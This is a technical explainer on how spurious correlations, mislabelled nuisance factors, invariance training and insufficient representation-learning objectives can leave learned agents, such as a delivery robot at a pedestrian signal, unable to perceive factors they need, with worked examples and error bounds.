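# Spurious factors of variation in training data, and how they leave learned agents blind to parts of the world

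## What factors of variation are, and how training data can hide them from an agent

A factor of variation is a way in which the examples in a dataset differ, such as the lighting in a photograph, the position of an object or the wording of an instruction. A program that learns from the examples has to respond to some of these factors and ignore the rest. When the data link a factor to the wrong thing, or make an important factor look unimportant, the trained program can act as if part of the world did not exist.

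A common teaching example is 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated pictures of a solid object in a room. The blog post *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* explains that six factors generate every picture: the colours of the floor, the wall and the object, and the object's scale, shape and orientation. The learner receives only the pixels. Nobody has a complete list of factors for real camera footage, and someone has to decide which ones are worth naming.

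### A robot at a crossing

An agent is a system that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. For example, a delivery robot may have to cross a street at a pedestrian signal. Its observation is the camera image it receives at a given moment. A neural network turns the image into a much shorter list of numbers, called the representation, which the robot uses to choose whether to wait or cross. The robot's policy is the rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to each situation. Engineers train the network and the policy on recordings of earlier crossings, which differ in signal colour, weather and camera angle.

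Signal colour is a needed factor because the right action depends on it in at least some situations the robot will meet. Camera angle never affects the right action, so it is a nuisance factor. Weather can also be a nuisance factor, although it is a needed factor for a robot that slips on ice. The dataset may include factor labels, which are annotations or groupings that give the learner the value of a factor ("rain") or mark it as something to ignore. A label is spurious if it marks a needed factor as a nuisance or groups the data by something unrelated to the task.

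Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, give the example of a self-driving car that cannot navigate safely because its representation contains no information about the colour of the stoplight. They say a representation aliases two states when it is the same for both. If it aliases a red light and a green light, no policy built on it can treat the two differently, however long the training lasts.

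### Measuring what a representation keeps

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. It is measured in bits, and each bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities.

*When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) works through a world small enough to check by hand. It has four equally likely states, which amount to two bits of uncertainty. At the crossing, these could be red and dry, red and wet, green and dry, and green and wet. The robot only has to get the signal right.

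| What the representation keeps apart | Bits about the situation | Bits about the right action | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red from green | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Dry from wet | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Everything except the two dry situations | 1.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| All four situations | 2 | 1 | 100% |

In the third row, the robot knows its situation exactly on wet days, which gives it two bits of information. On dry days it knows only that the day is dry, which gives it one bit, so the average is 1.5 bits. It has to guess the signal on every dry day, and it guesses wrong half the time. This representation holds more information about the world than the one in the first row but does the job worse, so a large total of retained information is not evidence that the robot can see the signal.

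### Four routes to blindness

Suppose that, by chance, every recording at a red signal comes from a rainy day and every recording at a green signal from a dry one. Rain then predicts waiting as well as the red light does, so a policy that waits in the rain and crosses in the dry makes no errors on the training data. The link between rain and red is a spurious correlation, a statistical link in the training data that does not hold where the agent is used, and the rule built on it is a shortcut. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the easiest predictive pattern first, sometimes to the exclusion of more informative ones. This bias may favour the shortcut here because rain changes the whole image, while the signal changes only a few pixels.

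The stock example is a classifier that recognises cows by the grass and fails on a cow in the desert. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the classic version for agents, in which a learner imitates a human driver from images that include the dashboard. The brake indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes, so the learner can come to brake because the indicator is lit, even though a hazard on the road caused both. More data does not always help. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) found that large pooled robot datasets are made up of disconnected fragments, each with little diversity, and that adding more data of the same kind can make generalisation worse.

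Mislabelling a factor can blind an agent to it even when the training data are well mixed. Dusk, headlights and shop windows all change the colours in an image, so an engineer may label signal colour as lighting and use invariance training to remove it. This training makes a representation carry no information about the labelled factor. Colour jitter, a cruder and very common method, randomly shifts the colours of each training image but keeps the recorded answer the same. It also teaches the agent to ignore colour, though nobody has explicitly labelled it. Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) warned in *Planckian Jitter* that this helps with objects such as cars, whose colour is arbitrary, but harms the recognition of birds or food. Wang and Veitch (2022) stated formally in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* that such a change is safe only if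 it alters nothing that bears on the answer. Recolouring a bird can break this condition because its new colours may be those of another species.

The problem has since appeared on a real robot arm. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, studied vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that map camera images and a written instruction to movements. They trained one with strong colour jitter to protect it against spotlights. On a standard simulated benchmark the jitter looked harmless, with 89.8% success against 89.4% without it. When the images were changed to greyscale, the ordinary policy dropped to 10.0%, while the jittered one stayed at 90.5%. The benchmark had rarely required a policy to tell objects apart by colour alone. When the physical arm had to pick a red or a blue ball on command, the jittered policy succeeded in 48.8% of 80 trials, against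 78.8% for the ordinary one, and wrong-colour grasps made up 90.2% of its failures. Jitter that left hue unchanged gave 95.0% success. A second VLA dropped less, from 47.5% to 40.0%, which is within the margin of error, but it confused the colours badly even without jitter.

Training can also lose the signal because the objective, the quantity that training maximises, doesn't require it. One popular method trains a representation so that the agent's action can be predicted from the representations before and after it. The robot's position before and after is enough to work out whether it drove or waited. The signal is outside the robot's control and doesn't help predict the action, so training may drop it without lowering the score. Rakelly and colleagues proved by counterexample that a representation can achieve the best possible score on this objective and still fail to distinguish states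 that call for different actions. This can happen even if the representation must also predict the immediate reward.

An evaluation score can also leave out a factor of variation. The driving benchmark used in *DriveZero* (2026) does not count red-light violations. When the researchers added a training reward for obeying traffic lights, the violation rate fell from 3.88% to 2.03%. All six aggregate benchmark scores also fell, so choosing between the two policies by score would favor the one that ran more red lights.

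The simplest way training data can hide a factor is by never varying it. If every recording shows a green signal, knowing the colour doesn't help predict whether to cross, and a policy that always crosses fits the data perfectly. The robot may still react to its first red light, perhaps because its network learnt about colours from other images, but the crossing data doesn't determine how. *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* points out that it is hard to know beforehand what the agent will have to cope with, which makes it hard to vary everything necessary in training.

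### Missing information and unused information

A robot may ignore the signal because information is missing, meaning that its representation no longer contains the signal's colour, or because information is unused, meaning that the representation contains the colour but the robot's actions do not depend on it. In the small example above, a representation that keeps only the weather has zero bits about the right action. A robot that keeps red apart from green but always waits has one bit in its representation and zero bits in its action. Both robots are right half the time, so they cannot be distinguished by accuracy alone.

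To test for missing information, researchers train a probe, a small separate model that predicts the factor from the representation. If good probes fail, the information is probably gone. But a successful probe doesn't show that the agent uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, found that how well a probe could predict a linguistic property from a language model's representations was not correlated with how much the property mattered to the model's task. Testing whether the agent uses the information requires an intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected. A counterfactual test changes the scene instead of the representation. For example, researchers can switch the signal from green to red, hold weather and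 camera angle fixed, and see whether the robot stops.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) applied both kinds of test to models that answer questions about pictures. Each of its 197 image pairs contained a normal image and a version edited to change the correct count, for instance by giving an ostrich a third leg. One model counted correctly in 138 of the normal images but in only 6 of the edited ones. Yet in about half of the cases where it gave the familiar number for an edited image, a probe on a middle layer put more than 50% probability on the true number. Swapping internal states between paired images showed that the answer came from the late layers, since swaps there changed it and swaps in the middle layers hardly did.

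Language-model agents show a similar gap. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three models navigate a small grid. In 34.2% to 58.3% of states, depending on the model, the agent chose a worse move while a probe on its internal state identified the best one. The reverse happened in at most 1.8% of states. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because the researchers had trained it on the right answers.

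A behavioural test alone cannot distinguish the two conditions. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that removing a pedestrian from the road ahead moved driving policies' plans only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as a night-style change of lighting did. This alarming result does not show whether the policies represented the pedestrian only faintly, or represented the pedestrian clearly but neglected that information.

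The repair depends on whether the information is missing from the representation or present but unused. No later stage can recover a distinction that the representation has lost, so missing information means retraining whatever produces the representation, on data and labels that make the factor relevant. Unused information may need only a change to the part that chooses actions. Luo and colleagues raised one agent's reward in a simulated web shop from 0.358 to 0.452 by adjusting its internal states as it ran, without retraining it.

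The colour-blind robot arm is mostly an example of this second case, although Watanabe and colleagues describe a visual encoder degraded into a greyscale processor. They froze the vision encoder in both the policy that reached 95.0% and its jittered counterpart, so jitter could not have changed it, and its output must have distinguished red from blue all along. The change was in the part trained on top of the encoder, which had learnt to disregard the difference.

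### Two meanings of "spurious"

Researchers use "spurious" in two different senses. *RePo* (Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for training agents from images, defines spurious variation as any feature that is irrelevant to the task and varies between recorded runs, such as a television in the background or changes in lighting. Jiang and colleagues use the word for a correlation that breaks when conditions shift. Wang and Veitch combine the two ideas by defining a spurious factor as one that affects the observation and is statistically associated with the correct answer but does not cause it.

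The crossing example shows how the two meanings differ. A camera angle that varies at random is spurious in the *RePo* sense but not in Wang and Veitch's, because it predicts nothing and offers no shortcut. If the pavement freezes, the robot needs to know the weather. If the data still pair rain with red, that correlation is spurious and will break in use, even though the weather is relevant. An engineer who confuses the two meanings may see the correlation break, label weather a spurious factor and have training remove it, even though the robot needs it. Using the separate terms "nuisance factor" and "spurious correlation" helps to avoid this mistake.

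Machine learning researchers often use "spurious" loosely. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) examined 287 papers and found that 44% judged a correlation by whether it generalises to new data, 36% by whether it is relevant to the task, and some by both. Only 12 papers used the causal definition from statistics. Even under that definition, a spurious correlation can be useful for prediction. The moon drives both brightness at night and the range of the tides, so a statistician would call the correlation between them spurious, but it is stable and could be used to predict tides quite well.

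### Whether to discard factors at all

All of this assumes that someone can tell the needed factors from the nuisances before training. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) were early to doubt this. They distinguished learning invariant features, which respond less to a chosen factor, from disentangling, which means storing different factors in separate parts of the representation. For them, the main difference is that disentangling preserves information. A robot with a disentangled representation can ignore signal colour while it drives along a pavement and use it at the kerb, whereas a robot made invariant to colour can't use it at the kerb.

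They advised disentangling as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical, because it is often hard to tell in advance which variations will matter, and the same features may later be used for several tasks that need different variations.

However, Zhu and colleagues argue that methods which try to preserve everything in the image often struggle in busy scenes, where much of what changes is both unpredictable and irrelevant. An agent may have to discard some information to learn at all. For that situation, Bengio and colleagues tentatively suggested first pruning the directions of variation least represented in the training data. But this rule is risky at the crossing, because if the engineers recorded almost entirely when the signal was green, signal colour would be among the first things pruned.

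Many methods for disentangling factors of variation look for features that vary independently. *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* notes that these methods cannot separate factors that are correlated in the data. In its example, a driving agent is trained where aggressive drivers often have green cars. The agent can encode colour and aggression as a single feature, and wrongly continue to treat them as one on roads where they are unrelated.

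## Deciding which factors the agent needs

After an engineer names the factors in a dataset, someone has to decide which ones the agent doesn't need. The answer seems obvious at a pedestrian crossing, but it is less obvious when a factor matters only several steps later or after something has gone wrong. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, has an exact test for such cases.

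### When two states may share a representation

The test that Rakelly and colleagues use applies to a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts over time. The model has a set of states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward, a number attached to each state. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

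The optimal Q-function, Q\*(s, a), gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. For the delivery robot, Q\*(red, cross) is low and Q\*(red, wait) is higher. An agent that knows Q\* can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value in each state.

Rakelly and colleagues define two standards for a representation φ:

- It is policy-sufficient if any two states it aliases have the same optimal action: φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies π\*(s₁) = π\*(s₂).
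- It is Q-sufficient if any two states it aliases have the same value for every action, including the bad ones: φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies Q\*(s₁, a) = Q\*(s₂, a) for all a.

Both standards are relative to a set of reward functions. A representation that omits shop signs may be sufficient for crossing the road but not for finding the bakery.

Every Q-sufficient representation is also policy-sufficient, because Q\* determines the best action. A policy-sufficient representation need not be Q-sufficient, which matters for an agent that has yet to learn its policy. Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, keeps an estimate of Q\* for each action in each represented state. After every step, it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the best estimate for the next state.

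Suppose a robot at a fork can turn left to depot A or right to depot B. Turning left earns 0, turning right earns 1, and unloading earns 10 at A and 2 at B, so turning left is better, by 10 to 3. A representation that aliases the depots is policy-sufficient, since unloading is the best action at both. But Q-learning then has a single estimate, v, for the value of being at either depot. Its estimates for the turns are v for left and 1 + v for right, so the robot turns right whatever v is.

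Jong and Stone proposed ignoring a feature when states that differ only in that feature share the same optimal action. Their rule requires a learned policy but no model of the environment, though it is vulnerable to the depot problem. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman state more generally that Q-learning converges to an optimal policy when the representation preserves Q\*, but can settle on a worse policy when the representation preserves only the optimal action.

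They illustrate this with a grid world whose four variables are two coordinates, a colour and a counter. The x coordinate alone determines the optimal action. Preserving the value of that action also requires y, and preserving Q\* requires x, y and the colour, because the colour affects the value of an action that the optimal policy does not take. Planning with x alone gives a suboptimal policy, so an agent may need a factor while it learns even if the finished policy can ignore it. Q-sufficiency sometimes keeps more factors than necessary, as it does here with the colour.

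A representation that predicts how good each state is, without distinguishing the actions, can fail to meet even the weaker standard. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park et al., 2026) shows this with an agent that walks along the number line towards a goal. The value of the agent's position depends only on its distance from the goal, so a representation that holds only the distance predicts the value perfectly, but it cannot distinguish a goal one step to the left from a goal one step to the right. The researchers also found that, in simulated tasks with cubes, policies whose goal representation came from value prediction succeeded much less often than policies whose representation came from action prediction, although both received perfect intermediate goals and the value estimates were reliable.

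### Three objectives for learning a representation

Engineers rarely know Q\* when they train a representation. They often have only recordings of states and actions, so they choose an objective they can compute from those. Rakelly and colleagues analysed three such objectives. In the formulas below, Z is the current representation, A is the action and Z′ is the representation one step later, or more than one step later in some versions.

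- **Forward information**, I(Z′; Z, A), measures how well the current representation and the action together predict the next representation.
- **State-only information**, I(Z′; Z), leaves out the action.
- **Inverse information**, I(A; Z′ | Z), measures how much the next representation reveals about the action, given the current one.

They call an objective sufficient only if every representation that maximises it is Q-sufficient, so a single counterexample shows that an objective is insufficient. They also assume favourable conditions, in which the data cover every state and the models fit perfectly. An objective that fails under these conditions offers no guarantee under worse ones.

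The state-only objective fails in a world with four places and two actions, which can be pictured as a road map with left and right turns. The places are two junctions, a city where the car earns a reward, and a suburb where it earns nothing. At the north junction, a left turn leads to the city and a right turn to the suburb, and at the south junction the turns are reversed. From either the city or the suburb, one turn leads to the north junction and the other to the south. The recorded driver turned left and right equally often.

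If the representation distinguishes all four places, the next place has 2 bits of uncertainty, of which 1 bit remains once the current place is known. The objective's value is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. If the representation aliases the two junctions, the uncertainty about the next place falls to 1.5 bits. The remaining uncertainty also falls, to 0.5 bits, because the city and the suburb now always lead to the same represented place. The value is still 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit, so training does not favor distinguishing the junctions.

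But the car must turn left at one junction and right at the other to reach the city. With the aliased representation, each turn appears to lead there half the time. Value iteration, a standard way of computing a policy, achieved a return of 0.5 with this representation and 1.0 with the full one. The forward objective includes the action, so it falls from 2 bits with four distinct places to 1 bit with the junctions aliased.

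The inverse objective, which predicts actions, can lose the signal at the crossing. Rakelly and colleagues give a similar traffic-light case in a less technical account of the work. A car approaches on red or on green, and it either stops or goes. Suppose the representation treats the two approaches as identical but distinguishes the four outcomes: stopping at red, running the red, going on green and stopping at green. Each outcome reveals the action, so the uncertainty about the action falls from 1 bit to 0 and the objective reaches its maximum. The agent still cannot tell whether to stop. Adding reward prediction doesn't help if both approaches have the same immediate reward. In the small world the researchers used for the proof, the return was again 0.5 instead of 1.0.

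The forward objective is sufficient. The full state maximizes this objective, because no summary of a state can carry more information about the future than the state itself. If a representation achieves the same value, adding the full state would not improve the prediction of the next state or of later rewards, since the present affects those rewards only through the next state. Q\* is the average of those future rewards, so two states with the same representation must have the same Q\*.

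This proof requires that rewards depend only on the state. Suppose a lamp shows a new random colour at every step, and the robot earns a point by pressing the matching button. The colour doesn't help predict the next state, so a representation can leave it out and still maximise the forward objective. The robot would then have to guess which button to press.

The representation is sufficient, but it keeps everything that can be predicted, whether or not it is useful. For a car, that includes objects well away from the road and the pavement. The representation can drop fresh random noise, but it must keep a neighbour's slowly turning windmill, because the windmill's motion is predictable. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no smaller representation would be sufficient for every possible task.

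### The catcher experiments

The proofs show that training may discard a needed factor, but a real network might keep it anyway. Rakelly and colleagues tested this with *catcher*, a simple video game in which the agent moves a paddle left or right to catch falling fruit. They recorded 50,000 transitions from an agent that moved at random, which was enough to cover the game's states. They then trained an image encoder on each objective, froze it, and trained a reinforcement learning agent on its output. Freezing the encoder prevented the game's rewards from restoring anything the encoder had discarded.

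The paddle has no influence on the fruit, so the inverse objective does not train the encoder to represent it. Agents with the inverse encoder learned more slowly and ended with lower returns. A decoder trained to recover the fruit's position from the representation had high error. Recordings from an optimal player did not solve the problem.

To test the state-only objective, the researchers replaced the paddle with a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. A single action sets the gripper's position, so under random play the current position doesn't help predict the next one. The decoder recovered the gripper's state from the state-only representation only about as well as chance. The best the agent could do was move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. A representation learned this way for a car could omit the state of its headlights for the same reason.

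Next, the researchers filled the background with ten new coloured circles at every step. The inverse encoder now failed in both games, and the state-only encoder still failed with the gripper. The gap between these two encoders and the forward one grew, perhaps because the two were representing circles instead of fruit. Agents that learned directly from the images, without training an encoder separately, also did poorly. The forward encoder worked well throughout, even when the circles moved predictably. But the researchers warn that a more complicated moving background could use up a small network's capacity.

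The inverse encoder was trained with an added penalty that removed surplus information. Without that penalty, it might have kept information about the fruit by accident. The state-only encoder lost information about the gripper even without such a penalty.

In another experiment, the researchers trained agents to reproduce near-optimal Q-values directly. The average error was about the same for sufficient and insufficient representations, but the policies built on the insufficient ones were worse. An engineer who checked only the average error could easily overlook the loss. The researchers suspect that small errors in a few states greatly changed the agents' behaviour.

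### Factors the agent cannot control

Some researchers still choose to discard what an agent can't control. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) trains a representation to reveal the agent's action and to make its own next value easy to predict. This resembles the sufficient forward objective but differs from it, because minimising prediction error favours leaving out anything hard to predict, whereas maximising forward information favours keeping whatever can be predicted.

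In a toy world with one dot that the agent controlled and another that moved at random, the representation kept only the controlled dot. In planning tests, the method roughly matched a rival on three simulated tasks and beat it by 84% to 59% on a fourth, which involved moving a cube. Success in all four depended on things the agent could move. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that the method may discard information that later tasks require, and they regard this as an advantage. It would be a serious fault in a robot facing a pedestrian signal with unpredictable timing, because the robot can't control the signal, just as the agent couldn't control the random dot.

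In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) divide factors more finely into three kinds: those the agent can change, those it cannot change but that affect what its actions do, and those it cannot change and that do not affect what its actions do. They train the agent to maximise its influence over its surroundings. They prove that, if the relevant dynamics are deterministic and sufficiently connected, the resulting representation can drop the third kind while keeping all factors of the first two. The representation is then sufficient for any reward that does not depend on the dropped factors.

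The method's safety at the crossing depends on that last condition. Ice changes where the robot stops when it brakes, so the representation keeps it. If signal colour matters only because the robot is penalised for crossing on red, it does not affect where the robot's actions take it. The guarantee then does not cover signal colour, even though the right action always depends on it.

### Factors needed only off the usual path

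A factor can also seem unnecessary because the agent always behaves the same way. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits* (2023). They imagine an office robot that fetches coffee through a corridor and makes copies in the printer room. When someone blocks the corridor, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room but comes back with copies, because in training it had entered that room only to make them. The robot's own habits created the spurious correlation between entering the room and being asked for copies.

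The main experiment uses a maze called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, then walks to the far end and must choose the goal of the same colour. The reward is +1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. The agent can remember past observations, and at first it has to remember the colour all the way. Once it has settled on an upper path for green and a lower path for purple, it can tell the colour from its location, so it can forget the signal without losing any reward.

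Suau and colleagues define the problem by comparing what the agent observes with what would happen if someone intervened. Under the optimal policy, an agent at the green goal always receives +1, because it goes there only after a green signal. If an experimenter places it there regardless of the signal, the reward may be +1 or −1. A policy confounds a representation when the rewards or transitions predicted from the representation differ between these two cases. They prove that if a policy lets the agent manage with only some of the variables in a minimal representation for the whole task, the policy confounds the reduced representation.

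They trained agents with PPO, an algorithm that learns from the current policy's experience, and tested them in a maze where a patch of ice pushed the agents from one path to the other. Returns on the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as the agents committed to their preferred paths. The ice only forced the agents into positions they could also have reached in the original maze.

The researchers also swapped the remembered signal from green to purple, left the other observations unchanged and measured how far the action probabilities moved. After 10,000 training steps, the swap had a strong effect near the end of the upper path. By 100,000 steps this effect had disappeared, while the effect at the starting position had grown. The agents had learned to use the signal at the end of the maze and then stopped using it there. Since the test measures only actions, it doesn't show whether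 the networks still represented the colour.

The same thing can happen to a factor the agent can observe. In another maze, the agent's observation includes its row, but its usual route never leaves the top row. The agent learns to ignore its row and fails when a diversion sends it to the bottom one.

More varied experience helped in some cases. DQN, which also learns from stored past experience, performed optimally on the icy maze with a store of 100,000 experiences but got worse with only 10,000. With the small store, continuing to take random actions 10% of the time could prevent the decline. PPO continued to perform well when the researchers replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. Random actions were not enough in Key2Door, a corridor where the agent must collect a key to open the door at the far end.

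Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found that the numbers used to update a policy also matter. Many algorithms make an action more likely in proportion to its advantage, which is its Q-value under the current policy minus the average value of the agent's situation. Suppose the agent's representation aliases several states. Let P be the share of one particular state and action among everything the agent does in those states, and let Q̃ be the average value of the rest. The overall average is P·Q + (1 − P)·Q̃. Subtracting it from Q gives

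advantage = (1 − P) × (Q − Q̃).

Updates are therefore small for common cases and large for rare ones. Suau calculated the effect in Key2Door for an agent that stands beside the door and represents only its location. Moving right has a Q-value of 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it doesn't.

| Chance of choosing the best action | Chance that the agent has the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
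|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With raw Q-values, every success trains the agent to move right at that location, and a failure without the key has no effect. If the update uses advantages instead, a rare failure counts heavily, and the agent learns to check for the key. Both methods give the same average update over unlimited data, but they differ in practice because each training batch is small and may contain no examples of the rare case.

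Agents trained on advantages did well in the altered versions of all three mazes, while agents trained on Q-values did badly. PPO normally uses advantages but failed earlier, and Suau hypothesizes that this is because most implementations rescale the advantages within each batch, which cancels the effect. Restoring the rescaling in Key2Door did make the agents fail. In the Frozen T-Maze, the agents trained on advantages also kept taking a variety of paths, so their wider experience may account for part of the benefit. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments and does not claim that advantages guarantee a sound representation.

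### Drawing up the list

These results suggest a way to list the needed factors before anyone labels a factor as a nuisance.

1. **List the tasks and situations, including the failures.** Walsh and colleagues solve several sample tasks, work out which features each one requires, and keep every feature that any of them requires. They warn that the list may be too short if the samples are few or the eventual task is rare. Someone should therefore add situations that ordinary recordings seldom contain, such as a blocked route, a start halfway through the task or a push off course.

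2. **Compare states that differ in one factor.** For each action, ask whether the return would differ if the agent took that action in both states and then did as well as it could. In a small simulator, an engineer can calculate the answer. Elsewhere it takes the judgement of someone who knows the task. Any difference is a reason to keep the factor, even if the best action is the same.

3. **Repeat the comparison under other conditions.** An ambulance siren makes no difference to a robot that is already waiting at red, but it matters a great deal on green. The comparison should include every state the agent could be in, whether or not its current policy goes there.

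4. **Note how training might lose each factor.** The inverse objective threatens factors outside the agent's control, and the state-only objective threatens those that a single action resets.

For the delivery robot, part of the list might look like this:

| Factor | When it matters | Can the robot change it? | Main risk in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal colour | At every crossing | No | Inverse objective |
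| Siren | When an ambulance approaches on green | No | Too few recordings; inverse objective |
| Ice | When the robot brakes or turns | No | Recordings made only in mild weather |
| Its own headlights | After dark | Yes | State-only objective |
| Camera angle | Never | No | None: it is a nuisance factor |

Rarity is a poor reason to drop a factor from the list. If an ambulance crosses against the signal once in 10,000 crossings, ignoring sirens lowers a robot's success rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. An ordinary evaluation would almost certainly miss this, so the case for including sirens has to rest on the harm a collision would do.

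## What is lost when a needed factor is labelled as irrelevant

A list of needed factors protects the delivery robot only if the labels in its dataset agree with the list. Suppose an engineer groups signal colour with lighting, labels lighting a nuisance and starts invariance training. Most of the theory of such training comes from fairness research, where the label is a person's sex or race and losing some accuracy may be acceptable for the sake of equal treatment. The same mathematics gives the accuracy lost to a wrong label, but here the loss brings no benefit.

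### How invariance training uses a label

Let X be the camera image, Y the right action and S the factor label, here red or green. The usual method has three networks. An encoder turns X into the representation Z, a predictor computes the action from Z, and an adversary guesses S from Z. Training repeats three steps:

1. The encoder processes a batch of images, and the predictor and the adversary produce their answers from its output.
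2. The training program adjusts the predictor to make fewer mistakes about Y, and the adversary to make fewer mistakes about S.
3. It then adjusts the encoder to lower the predictor's error and raise the adversary's. If the adversary can still recover the colour, the encoder incurs a penalty, and the adjustment weakens whatever gave the colour away.

Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, write the encoder's objective as a single quantity to minimise:

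(1 − λ) × (predictor's error about Y) − λ × (adversary's error about S).

The engineer chooses λ, which lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the label has no effect, and close to 1 the objective is almost entirely to hide S. No term in the objective depends on whether S is really a nuisance. If the robot needs the colour, only the penalty for prediction error keeps it in the representation, and a large λ outweighs that penalty.

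An adversary can miss some of what Z reveals. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) points out that the adversary's limited capacity makes the independence only approximate. Sadeghi and colleagues give a case where the choice of error measure causes the problem. The input is the cosine of a hidden number, plus a little noise, and the label is the sine. The cosine nearly fixes the size of the sine but not its sign, so an adversary trained on squared error does best by always guessing zero. Training then shows no leak, although Z still carries information about S. This is a defect in fairness work, but when a needed factor has been labelled as irrelevant, it could preserve that factor by luck.

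Another version replaces the adversary with a direct penalty on the dependence between Z and S, for instance by adding λ × I(Z;S) to the predictor's error. The mutual information I(Z;S) is zero exactly when Z and S are independent, so in principle this penalty covers every kind of dependence. But mutual information is very hard to compute when the representation Z has many continuous features. Sadeghi and colleagues instead use a measure that sums the squared covariances between each feature of Z and many different functions of S.

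### The error that a wrong label forces

If Z is independent of S, so is any action the robot computes from Z alone. This is enough to derive a minimum error.

Let Y = 1 mean that the robot should wait and Y = 0 that it should cross. Let S = 1 mean red and S = 0 green. Write p₁ for P(Y=1|S=1), the share of red signals at which the robot should wait, and p₀ for P(Y=1|S=0), the same share at green. A policy that is independent of the colour waits equally often at both, at some rate r. At red it should wait at a share p₁ of the crossings and does wait at a share r. Each mistake accounts for only one crossing's worth of that difference, so the error rate at red is at least |p₁ − r|. By the same reasoning the error rate at green is at least |r − p₀|. Adding the two gives

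error at red + error at green ≥ |p₁ − r| + |r − p₀| ≥ |p₁ − p₀|.

Zhao and Gordon proved this bound for every possible encoder and predictor, so a larger network or a better training algorithm can't avoid it. At least one of the two groups must have an error rate of half the gap or more.

Suppose the signal is red half the time, and at 10% of crossings a police officer overrules it, waving the robot across on red or stopping it on green. The colour then agrees with the right action 90% of the time. The camera shows both the signal and the officer, so a robot trained without the label can be right every time. With the label, the gap is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 0.8 and average at least 0.4, so the best possible accuracy falls from 100% to 60%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

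Several quite different policies reach that 60%:

| Share of crossings at which the robot waits, on either colour | Errors at red | Errors at green | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 80%, all needless waits | 60% |
| 50% | 40%, all unsafe crossings | 40%, all needless waits | 60% |
| 10% | 80%, all unsafe crossings | 0% | 60% |

The first policy inconveniences people waiting for their parcels, while the last drives into traffic at four out of five red signals. Neither the bound nor the average accuracy gives a reason to prefer one policy over the other.

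Groups of unequal size make this worse. Zhao and Gordon note that the average error can be small even when the error for a minority group is large. If only 5% of the recorded signals are red and everything else is as before, the policy that waits 10% of the time makes no mistakes at green but still crosses unsafely at 80% of reds. Its accuracy is 96%, so an engineer who looked only at that number might conclude that the label had done little harm.

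### When the cost is zero

If S and Y are independent, p₁ equals p₀ and the bound disappears. Camera angle is an example. The robot at the crossing should wait equally often whether the camera points slightly left or slightly right, so removing the angle need not reduce accuracy. Invariance training is meant for this case.

A factor can be necessary for a task even if it doesn't correlate with the right action, so a lack of correlation doesn't show that the factor is irrelevant. Suppose, in a simplified version of the robot arm that has to pick up a red or a blue ball on command, that the red ball is on the left half the time and the command is "red" half the time, independently and at random. Knowing only that the left ball is red then doesn't help predict whether the arm should reach left. The ball's colour has no correlation with the right action, even though the arm can't do the task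 without seeing colour.

The effect of removing colour depends on whether the encoder receives the command as well as the image. An encoder that receives both can combine them into "reach left", which is independent of the left ball's colour and contains all the policy needs. If the encoder receives only the image, removing the colour leaves the policy to guess, and it picks the right ball half the time. The trade-off theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the encoder's input determines the right action. That assumption fails for a camera encoder that processes images before any instruction reaches the network.

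### How much information survives

The bound on errors has a counterpart in bits. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, ask how much a representation can reveal about Y if it reveals nothing about S. Their answer, for a yes-or-no label and a yes-or-no action that the input fully determines, is

H(Y) − |p₁ − p₀| × H(S).

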